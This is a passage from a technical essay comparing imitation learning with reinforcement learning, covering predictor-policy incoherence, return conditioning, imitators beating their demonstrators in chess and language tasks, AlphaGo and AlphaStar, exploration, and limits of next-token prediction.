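In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) identify another failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. In their example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond but later chooses a heart always loses.

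Suppose the recordings show people choosing at random. After a first diamond, they win only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which has a probability of 1/4. After a first heart, they win with probability 1/2. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a winner started with a diamond:

$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\frac12 \times \frac14}{\frac12 \times \frac14 + \frac12 \times \frac12} = \frac13$$

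A model asked for a win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, less often than the random players did. When it does, it plays the next two cards perfectly, because every winner with that start chose two more diamonds. Its first choice reflects how badly the demonstrators would have played after a diamond, even though it would play well from there itself. Overall it wins two thirds of its games, while random play wins 3/8 and the best strategy always wins.

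The model's prediction of the random players is exactly right, so a larger model or more random games would still give 1/3. If one player in a hundred were good and always chose three diamonds, the probability would rise only to 0.35. It would reach 1 if the recordings labelled those players as experts and the user asked for an expert's move. Skill labels helped AlphaStar in this way. The failure is most serious when good demonstrators are rare and nothing in the input identifies them.

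The random games contain enough information to play perfectly. Offline RL would learn from them that three diamonds always win, so it would value a first diamond at 1. This supports Levine's view that imitation wastes good data. In auto-suggestive delusion, by contrast, the recordings lack information that the demonstrators used.

### Retraining on the model's own games

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes the incoherence. The model plays while asked for a win, and its developers keep the games it won, train it on those, and repeat. In the card game, the model already plays perfectly after a first diamond, so from the second round onwards a diamond wins twice as often as a heart. The odds of starting with a diamond then double in each round:

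| Model | Probability of a first diamond | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After four | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The general proof works backwards from the last decision. There, each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates, so the probability of choosing the best action, or one of the best if several tie, approaches 1. Once the last decision is nearly perfect, the success rates of the actions before it reflect good play afterwards, and the same argument applies to them. Repeating this for each earlier decision shows that the whole policy approaches the best one.

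The theorem covers tasks with finitely many situations and actions, a fixed length, and a win or loss at the end. The original policy must give every action a nonzero probability, and each new model must fit its data exactly. Under these conditions, retraining also corrects the mistake about luck in the example where the good action wins 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. The odds of choosing the good action grow ninefold in each round, from even to 9 to 1 and then 81 to 1. Retraining wouldn't help a user who kept asking for 10 points from gamble A, because the developers would keep only the lucky games.

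Each round uses the ordinary imitation loss, but this is no longer imitation-only training because the model trains on its own successful attempts, as in STaR and ReST. The original recordings can't replace the new games because they show how often the demonstrators won after a first diamond, not how often the model would.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, so retraining could not show it any new ones. When asked to win against a random opponent, it scored 0.71 moving first, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. After two rounds of retraining on 10,000 of its own games, it scored 0.83. The extra training might account for some of the gain, since the first model may not have fitted its data perfectly.

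They also suggest that developers might sometimes leave these flaws in place on purpose, to keep a powerful model from being good at dangerous tasks.

### Asking only for what the agent controls

Defenders of return conditioning can reply that many useful environments involve little chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for such cases. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that a step has an unusual result, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of recordings, from any starting situation, that achieved the requested return. If each step is worth at most one point, a model with unlimited data and a suitable request satisfies

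$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 3\right)T^2$$

where $\pi^\star$ here is the best possible policy, not the demonstrator. With $T = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is at most 1.3 points out of 10. If only one recording in a hundred achieved the requested return, the bound rises to 10.3 and guarantees nothing.

When outcomes don't depend on chance, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model plays perfectly, as long as some recordings from every starting situation achieved the best return. For example, if a first heart in the card game always scored half a point, asking for one point would produce three diamonds every time. The traveller at home would still be stuck, because no recording that starts at home succeeded.

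In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that repeats the procedure on its own new episodes comes close to the best policy if the environment is finite and close enough to deterministic. When the environment is less deterministic, a tiny change to it can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goal.

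When chance matters more, the user can ask for something that the agent controls. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome wouldn't help predict how the environment responds to each action. "The player chose A" meets this condition, but "the gamble paid 10" doesn't, because it reveals the gamble's result.

The ESPER method sorts recorded episodes into groups that reveal as little as possible about chance events. It then replaces each episode's return with an estimate of its group's average. Every episode of gamble A gets a label of −8 and every episode of B gets 5, so a request for 5 selects B. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, compared with 0.80 for Decision Transformer and 0.61 for CQL. In the number puzzle 2048, the scores were 0.81, 0.57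 and 0.70, respectively.

ESPER's final policy still learns only to predict recorded actions. But the averages estimate how good each kind of behaviour is, and RL uses the same sort of estimate to choose actions. Asking for a good outcome works better because earlier training has separated good decisions from good luck.

### Recent results

Newer experiments raise doubts about how much the request itself contributes. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared Decision Transformer with cloning the top 10% of episodes on nine D4RL datasets, altered so that all the reward came at the end of each episode. The clone did better on seven of them and averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. The difference in averages is small compared with the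 variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that the two methods are about equally good.

This makes sense when episodes either succeed or fail, since asking for success selects the same recordings as a filter would. But a filter throws away data, which can matter when data is scarce. In Chen and colleagues' test on the Atari game Pong, Decision Transformer scored 106, while a clone trained on the best 10% of the data scored 2.5. A clone trained on all the data scored 85 without any request for a good outcome, so most of that advantage came from having more examples.

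Choosing which return to request can also be difficult. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that tuning can take much more work when the best target return is unknown. If engineers find it by trying several values in the environment, they are using feedback that the recordings didn't contain.

Stitching remains a problem, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "the central limitation" of this family of models. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) addresses it by also training a supervised method to maximise the probability of reaching a goal, which moves the method closer to RL. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) stays closer to imitation. It adds a training objective that shapes how the network represents situations,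 so that a cloned policy can combine parts of different episodes without planning or estimating the values of actions.

Larger networks may also help. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that recorded paths in complex environments almost never cross exactly, so even offline RL must rely on its network to treat similar situations alike. They trained agents to move boxes around a grid, then tested them on combinations of start and goal that they had never practised. Some agents learned values from the rewards that actually followed, and others from estimates of the next situation's value, as in the offline RL rule above. The second kind did slightly better, but enlarging the network helped much more. Both kinds still struggled to combine familiar moves when there were many boxes. Unlike pure imitators,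 these agents collected their own experience and learned values, so the results only indirectly support the hope that larger networks will let pure imitators stitch.

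## Whether an imitator can beat its demonstrators

The card-game model, when prompted to win, outperformed the random players it had learned from, so an imitator can beat its average demonstrator. The fourth premise is more interesting if it refers to the best demonstrator, and many researchers treat that limit as almost true by definition. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that imitators are not generally designed to outperform their experts. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that methods that ignore an expert's fallibility will reproduce the expert's mistakes.

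Both are right that the training objective is to match the demonstrator. But a program that uses the policy doesn't have to sample its moves from the copied probabilities.

### Removing noise

Suppose that in every position each demonstrator plays the right move 60% of the time and each of two wrong moves 20% of the time. A perfect clone that samples its moves from the same probabilities is also right 60% of the time. If the program instead always plays the clone's most likely move, it is right every time. In a task that needs ten right moves in a row, sampling succeeds 0.6% of the time and playing the most likely move always succeeds, with the same trained network.

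Programs usually control this choice with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the policy acts as trained. At $\tau = 0.5$ the right move in the example has an 82% probability, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the probability approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature requires no reward or new data.

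Always playing the most likely move works like a vote among the demonstrators, so it fails when they share a mistake. If 60% of the recorded moves in a position are the same blunder and 40% are right, an exact copy of the demonstrators is right 40% of the time, while this policy is never right. The right move can win without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give this idea a formal treatment. Their term "transcendence" means that a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the $k$ demonstrators who produced its data. They assume that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any position. A model that fits the data perfectly then outputs the average of their probabilities, $\bar f$, and its reward $R$ is the average of their rewards:

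$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

An imitator that copies its demonstrators exactly therefore can't beat the best of them in this setting, however much data it has. Sampling from the imitator at a low temperature can make it better than the best demonstrator. This can happen even with a single demonstrator, such as one who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random.

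An imitator can also beat its demonstrators when they are specialists. Suppose three players face positions with ten legal moves, only one of them right. Each player knows the answer in a different third of the positions and guesses in the rest, so each is right 40% of the time. In any position, the average of their move probabilities is 0.4 for the right move and about 0.07 for each other move. A policy that always picks the most likely move under this average is never wrong, because the players' wrong guesses are spread over nine moves.

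### Chess models above their rating cap

To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess site Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each model learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated the models by having each play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

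At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95%, so the model capped at 1000 was much better than anyone it had learned from. It exceeded its cap only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after moves that the first model chose at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was over five percentage points. The lower temperature also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

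The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play above that rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough. In common positions, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. On this account, a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes random errors. The player rated 1500 may lack knowledge that the stronger player has, and a vote among players rated 1500 can't supply it.

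Three datasets are thin evidence for this explanation, and the measure of diversity leaves out most middlegame positions because hardly any occur twice. A limit in the models could also explain the result. The two successful models ended up at about the same rating and the third didn't get beyond it, so 1500 may be near the best that a small network can do without seeing the board. Either way, the experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat its best teacher. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues claim no more than that, and they stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert can't.

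### Recombining what different people know

An imitator can improve on its demonstrators by removing noise, but it might also combine skills that different people had, or discover something that none of them knew. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, studies noise removal and recombination, and divides recombination into two kinds.

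The easier kind is choosing whom to imitate. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 50%. But people write more about what they know. If the lawyer wrote nine tenths of the answers to legal questions and the cryptographer nine tenths of the others, an exact copy of the data is right $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the time. It beats both experts without any change in temperature, because they no longer contribute equally to every question. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a gain requires

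$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ answers question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the recorded answers to it that came from $a$. The better expert on a question must, on the whole, be the one who answers it more often.

They tested both noise removal and expert selection with a large network of invented facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with their own errors, wrote paragraphs about these facts, and they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the paragraphs. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. When the experts wrote mainly about their own specialities and there were enough of them, the model came close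 to perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

The harder kind of recombination is answering questions that no single expert could. For example, naming the language spoken in a fictional singer's birthplace might require one expert who knows where the singer was born and another who knows which language people speak there. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts, plus 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that required two experts, against 20% for a baseline that guessed from simple statistics. Describing the separate facts in more varied language raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%, because each step was then a question some expert could answer.

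This is the traveller's problem, and here too a network can partly solve it without offline RL. Recombining knowledge can also take a model much further beyond its demonstrators than removing noise can. Nobody knows everything in a library, so a model that could reliably combine its contents would have broader knowledge than any person, and might solve problems that had stayed open only because nobody had read both of the relevant books. However, Abreu and colleagues used simple, fixed facts, and they note that their framework does not cover discovering new skills.

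### A teacher that searches

Supervised learning has produced chess programs rated far above 1500. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters that reached a grandmaster-level Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. The network estimates the value of each legal move without looking ahead, and the program plays the one with the highest estimate.

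The positions came from ten million human games, but Stockfish 16 supplied the answers at full strength. It searched for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, producing about 15 billion labels, which would have taken a single processor nearly 8,900 days. The trained model therefore far surpassed the people whose games it used, but it was imitating Stockfish rather than them. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from a rival chess project, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Developers of language models distil reasoning in a similar way.

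The student stayed well below its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the student was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2711 at the setting that produced the labels. The network of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by RL from games against itself, was rated up to 2418 without search. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely that their method could significantly outperform its teacher. Voting corrects little when all the labels come from one teacher whose errors are systematic. The student's rating against people also involved some search. The network had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning, so when it gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program checked those estimates with Stockfish and, if they were confirmed, used Stockfish to choose among the moves.

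Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small model by behaviour cloning, so it learned to predict only Stockfish's chosen move rather than the value of every legal move. It solved 66% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83% for a model of the same size that learned values. Most of this gap seems to come from the number of labels, since a position has one best move but about 30 legal moves to evaluate. Supervised learning can clearly absorb much of what a search finds, but the search still has to be run, and in this case Stockfish did that optimisation.

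### What reinforcement learning added in Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player in 2015, began as an imitator. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a 13-layer network on about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go server. It predicted 57% of their moves in held-out positions. Without search, its Elo rating was 1517, between those of two other programs, Pachi (1298, ranked 2 dan) and Zen (1888, ranked 6 dan). That puts the imitator at roughly 3 or 4 dan, well below the people it had copied. Strong players read many moves ahead, and a network that chooses moves without doing so may have been unable to reproduce the results of that reading.

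DeepMind then copied the network and trained the copy by RL on games against earlier versions of itself. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator, an advantage of at least 240 Elo points. This comparison is unusually clean because the networks had the same structure, RL started from the imitator's weights, and neither network used search. Extra computing power is also unlikely to explain the result, since the RL stage took one day on 50 GPUs after about three weeks of supervised training. However, the RL network sampled its moves from its output probabilities. If the imitator did too, sampling at a lower temperature might have given it part of the gain without RL.

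The complete AlphaGo had a rating of 2890, but most of the difference from 1517 doesn't measure the value of RL over imitation, because the complete program also used search and a second network that estimated who was winning. Inside the search, the imitator's suggestions worked better than those of the stronger RL network. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on one.

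*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. The program started from random play and searched before each move. Its network was then trained to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. Much of this training is imitation in form, since the network copies a demonstrator, but the demonstrator is the same network with search added, and it improves with every round.

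For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. A network can evidently play Go better while predicting human moves less accurately. The two networks also learned from different experience. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, about 30 times as many as the 160,000 in the KGS data used for the original AlphaGo, and it ran 1,600 search simulations before each move. Self-play with search beat training on a fixed set of human games, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the number of games, the search or the reward.

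More famous results are harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised processors against its opponent's 48. But it also had a better network design, and in tests on a fixed set of games, the two main changes in that design added about 1,200 Elo points. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185, while AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but started with human data and some hand-designed inputs, was rated 4,858. Master also learned by RL, so this comparison provides little evidence about imitation alone. Removing search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating to 3,055, a far larger change than the gap between it and Master.

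AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are better evidence of discovery. Go players have developed standard sequences over many generations. During training, AlphaGo Zero found several of these for itself, and it eventually preferred variations that professionals hadn't known.

An exact imitator would have trouble making such a discovery. Suppose a brilliant but strange move has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the recordings. At a low temperature, the imitator never plays it. At a temperature of 1, the imitator plays it once in 10,000 times, but it also plays many rare moves that are bad, and its training gives it no way to distinguish them. A program that learns from results would play the move more often after winning with it. Predicting human players better doesn't help, because better predictions give the move an even lower probability. Asking the imitator for the move of a player stronger than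 any in the data, in the spirit of Jang's recipe, might help, but only by extrapolation.

### What it added in StarCraft

AlphaStar offers a comparison of imitation and RL that doesn't involve search. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3500, the top 22%. They then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200. The imitator's average rating in online games against people was 3699, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of RL, three agents, one for each of the game's races, were rated between 5835 and 6275, above 99.8% of players. They were more than 2,000 points above the imitator, in a rating system where a 568-point advantage means winning about 84% of games.

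The imitator also finished about 2,500 points below the players it had been fine-tuned on, so neither noise removal nor recombination made up for what it had failed to learn. A game lasts for thousands of actions and hides much of the opponent's activity, so small errors could compound. In fairness to imitation, Vinyals and colleagues wanted this first network to play in many different ways, as a starting point for RL, and didn't try to make it as strong as possible. The RL stage also used far more computing power, training 12 agents at once with 16,000 simultaneous games for each.

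Human data remained important throughout that stage. The agents started from the imitator's weights, paid a penalty for departing from its behaviour, and for part of the time earned rewards for following strategies taken from human games. In a smaller experiment with the same game, the researchers removed these aids:

| Training | Elo rating in the smaller experiment |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
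| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1540 |

Imitation alone did far better than RL alone here, the opposite of the result in Go. An agent that fights competently with ground units will almost never discover by accident the long series of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well, and its first attempts will make it lose more often. People had already discovered these steps, and an imitator could learn them from the recordings.

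### Who decides which data to collect

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that no learning method can avoid exploration. Any finite dataset leaves out some facts and stops changing once it is complete. A virtual assistant trained on a fixed set of conversations will fall behind as products, events and language change. Someone then has to decide what data to collect next, and that decision is exploration, even if the model itself never explores. This argument generalizes the objection that recordings of squirrels don't show how to build a nut harvester.

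Jiang and colleagues apply the same criticism to most RL. An agent in a fixed simulator can choose which of the simulator's situations to visit, but it can't encounter anything the designers left out. This hardly matters for Go, because the rules define the game completely. But an assistant trained on simulated websites may fail on real ones with a new design.

Nor is it enough for a model to train on whatever it happens to encounter. If an assistant finds good prices on Amazon, it will shop there more often, collect more data about Amazon and get better at using that site, until it never looks anywhere else. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a fixed point. If $D(\theta)$ is the data that a model with parameters $\theta$ collects and $L$ is its loss, the model stops improving at any $\theta^*$ for which

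$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[L(z, \theta)\big]$$

The model is then the best possible for data it selected itself. To get past this point, something has to look for problems that the model can't yet solve but could soon learn to, and whose solutions don't conflict with what it has learned elsewhere.

Defenders of imitation can reasonably reply that humanity has already done the exploring. People have spent thousands of years trying things and written down much of what they found, including many of their failures. They are still doing so, and developers can add the results to the next dataset. Jiang and colleagues themselves count this as a legitimate way to collect data. Their argument establishes only that someone must explore, not necessarily the learner. AlphaStar shows how valuable other people's exploration can be.

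The reply is weakest where people had no reason to explore or no way to record what they learned. Nobody has written down the mistakes a new model will make, so DAgger has to collect corrections. Much physical skill has never been put into words. Even a thorough human record can be incomplete. Go has simple rules and people have studied it seriously for a very long time, yet self-play still found good moves that professionals had missed. An imitator might produce such a move by recombining ideas from its data, but someone would still have to play it and record the result before the next imitator had any evidence that it was good.

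## Whether predicting text amounts to acting

The record of what people have tried helps an imitator only if predicting their words teaches it to do what they did. Sutton objects that prediction has no goal. The best reply is that the people who wrote the text had goals. Suppose a base model reads a bug report, followed by the commands a programmer typed while tracking down the fault. Each command depended on the programmer's goal of fixing the program and beliefs about where the fault was. A model that predicts the commands well must therefore have inferred something equivalent to that goal and those beliefs. It can then continue as such a programmer would, even past the end of the recorded commands. If engineers connect the model to a real computer, its predicted commands run and may fix the program.

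Predicting text amounts to acting only if the model infers goals from text, keeps to them while it writes, and has the skills to achieve them.

### Inferring the writer's goals

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes how goals get into text. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, which lead to an intention $I$, which leads to the text $U$:

$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(B,D)\; p(I \mid B,D)\; p(U \mid I)$$

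The model is trained only on $U$, but representing $B$ and $D$ helps it predict, because the opening of a text is evidence about $B$ and $D$, and they are evidence about the rest of the text.

Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopaedia built from two sets of statements, here called red and blue. A third of the authors believed the red statements, a third believed the blue ones, and a third believed both, contradictions included. Each article listed ten statements by one unnamed author. Suppose the sets are the same size and don't overlap. If an article opens with $n$ red statements, its author either believes only red ones or believes both and happened to pick red every time, so

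$$P(\text{red author} \mid n \text{ red statements}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-n}}$$

Under the same assumptions, perfect reasoning could identify an author's type 67% of the time after one statement and 97% after five. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article 98% of the time, about as well as perfect reasoning from five statements. When the network started in its average state for red authors, it wrote like one 89% of the time.

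Andreas also reviews evidence from real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and setting the unit's value higher or lower changed the tone of the reviews that the network wrote. Li and colleagues edited a model's internal representation of a beaker so that it represented the beaker as empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out.

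The evidence about goals comes from questions that people on the internet mostly answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the models' answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the models must have encoded more correct information than their default answers showed. But 42% of the answers to the professor prompt were still wrong, and Andreas claims only that models represent limited parts of a writer's state of mind.

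### Whose goal it is

None of this gives the model a goal of its own. The encyclopaedia network writes as a red author in one run and a blue author in the next. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus calls any model trained by self-supervised prediction a "simulator", because repeatedly sampling from its predictions can play out a process like those in its data. On this view, a goal belongs to the simulated character. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly proposed describing chatbots as engaged in role play. They pointed out that a chatbot playing twenty questions need not have chosen an object. If the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

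For competence at a single task, it makes little difference whether the model has a goal of its own or predicts what someone with that goal would do. A command that repairs a program works in either case.

It matters more for reliability. The model can infer the goal and the character only from the text so far, which includes its own mistakes. Suppose skilled programmers make a visible slip in 1% of their commands and careless ones in 10%, and a model initially assigns equal probability to each type of author. After one slip of its own, the odds are ten to one that the author is careless, so an accurate predictor will then produce more careless commands. This is the auto-suggestive delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, applied to skill instead of hidden facts. A long record of good work before the slip would weaken the effect, as would a prompt that reliably identifies the author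 as an expert.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Even a model that has identified the author may lack the author's skills. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting text takes at least as much skill as writing it, and often more. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone could write the line "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97, but a model has to factorise 8633 to predict the 89. Similarly, a scientist can report a surprising result after running an experiment, while a model has to predict the result in advance. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general idea that learning to predict text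 means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

This refutes the idea that the training objective stops rewarding improvement once a model reaches human level. Yudkowsky also concludes that a language model's task is harder than being a human, but several commenters on his essay dispute this. They point out that being human has no fixed ceiling either, since more intelligent people do better at it. They also argue that the lowest possible loss on a task shows little about the loss a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky's own example illustrates the second objection, because he accepts that GPT models won't learn to factorise large numbers, however much that would lower their loss.

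The essay also points out that GPT-4 has to predict words that someone may have spent days choosing, using a fixed number of internal steps per token. This is a reason to expect great skill if training succeeds, but equally a reason to expect training to fail, because the text usually doesn't record the work that went into choosing those words.

### When the working is in the data

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset with intermediate steps from which next-token training learns a close approximation. This holds even for linear predictors, which score each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far. A linear predictor can't do much in one step, but each token it generates becomes an input to the next step, so in $T$ tokens it can compute what a circuit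 with $T$ simple gates computes.

Intermediate steps can make it much easier to learn parity, the task of saying whether an unknown subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones. Learning parity by gradient descent from questions and final answers alone takes on the order of $2^n$ training steps, about $10^{15}$ for 50 bits. Even a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently if the data include a number of intermediate tokens proportional to $\log n$. Malach also trained a simple network without attention, the mechanism that transformers rely on, to multiply four-digit numbers, using fully worked solutions for three quarters of all possible pairs. The network got 96.9% of a sample of the remaining pairs exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 on the same kind of problem.

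Malach suggests that if some program could produce general intelligence, a next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data. In the proof, however, that data comes from running the program itself. The proof therefore shows that a model can learn any efficient procedure by imitation when every step is demonstrated, but not that it can find a procedure nobody has written out.

Ordinary text varies greatly in how much of the writer's working it includes. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a finished program leaves out most of the debugging. Forum threads, laboratory notebooks and software revision histories keep more of this material. The failed attempts may even help a model learn. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compared small transformers trained to find shortest paths from two kinds of worked solution.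 One kind was efficient, and the other was a less efficient search that followed one route at a time and backtracked. The transformers learned the less efficient kind more readily.

### A choice that next-token training fails to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show what can happen when the working is missing. Their path-star task uses a graph in which several arms of equal length extend from a central node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the central node and the end of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to that end. For example, if the connections are 4→9, 7→2, 4→7 and 9→5, the path from 4 to 2 is 4, 7, 2. The path is easy to find by starting at 2, because only 7 leads to 2 and only 4 leads to 7.

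Ordinary next-token training gives the model the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. Given 4 and 7, the model can predict 2 by finding the connection that starts at 7, without considering the goal. The same shortcut works for every node after the first choice, however long the arms are. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

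The shortcut also makes the first choice harder to learn. Once the model has mastered the shortcut, the later nodes provide no more useful training signal, so only the token for the first choice does. Predicting that token correctly requires tracing the whole arm back from the goal, and training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If each of five steps could use any of ten operations, training would have to find one combination among 100,000 with no indication of progress.

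Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same size and shape they chose the correct arm only about as often as guessing would. When the researchers started a model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end. The model fails at the first decision and then carries out the wrong plan almost perfectly, so its errors don't compound.

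Training on the same paths in reverse order solved the problem, because each step back from the goal is a simple lookup. The result doesn't contradict Malach's, since the reversed path supplies intermediate steps that the original data don't provide before the model has to choose. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) also connects the two results by showing that parity problems can be embedded in star graphs.

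### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that harder tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on an early choice, would suffer in the same way. Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the failure is much easier to avoid than this suggests. Standard models can learn small path-star graphs if the training includes easier versions of the problem, made, for example, by hiding some of the earlier tokens, varying the length of the arms, or sometimes asking for the path to a node partway along an arm. These changes keep the dataset or the training close to ordinary next-token prediction.

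Frydenlund also questions whether planning is the difficulty. In one test, models had to write out the first and last node of every arm before answering, so they did not yet have to choose an arm. Only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task, because the models couldn't learn to trace an arm from one end to the other. Small changes to the task are enough to make it learnable, so Frydenlund expects the problem to be weaker or absent in more complex tasks. However, none of the remedies worked reliably on larger graphs, and Frydenlund tested only small models trained from scratch.

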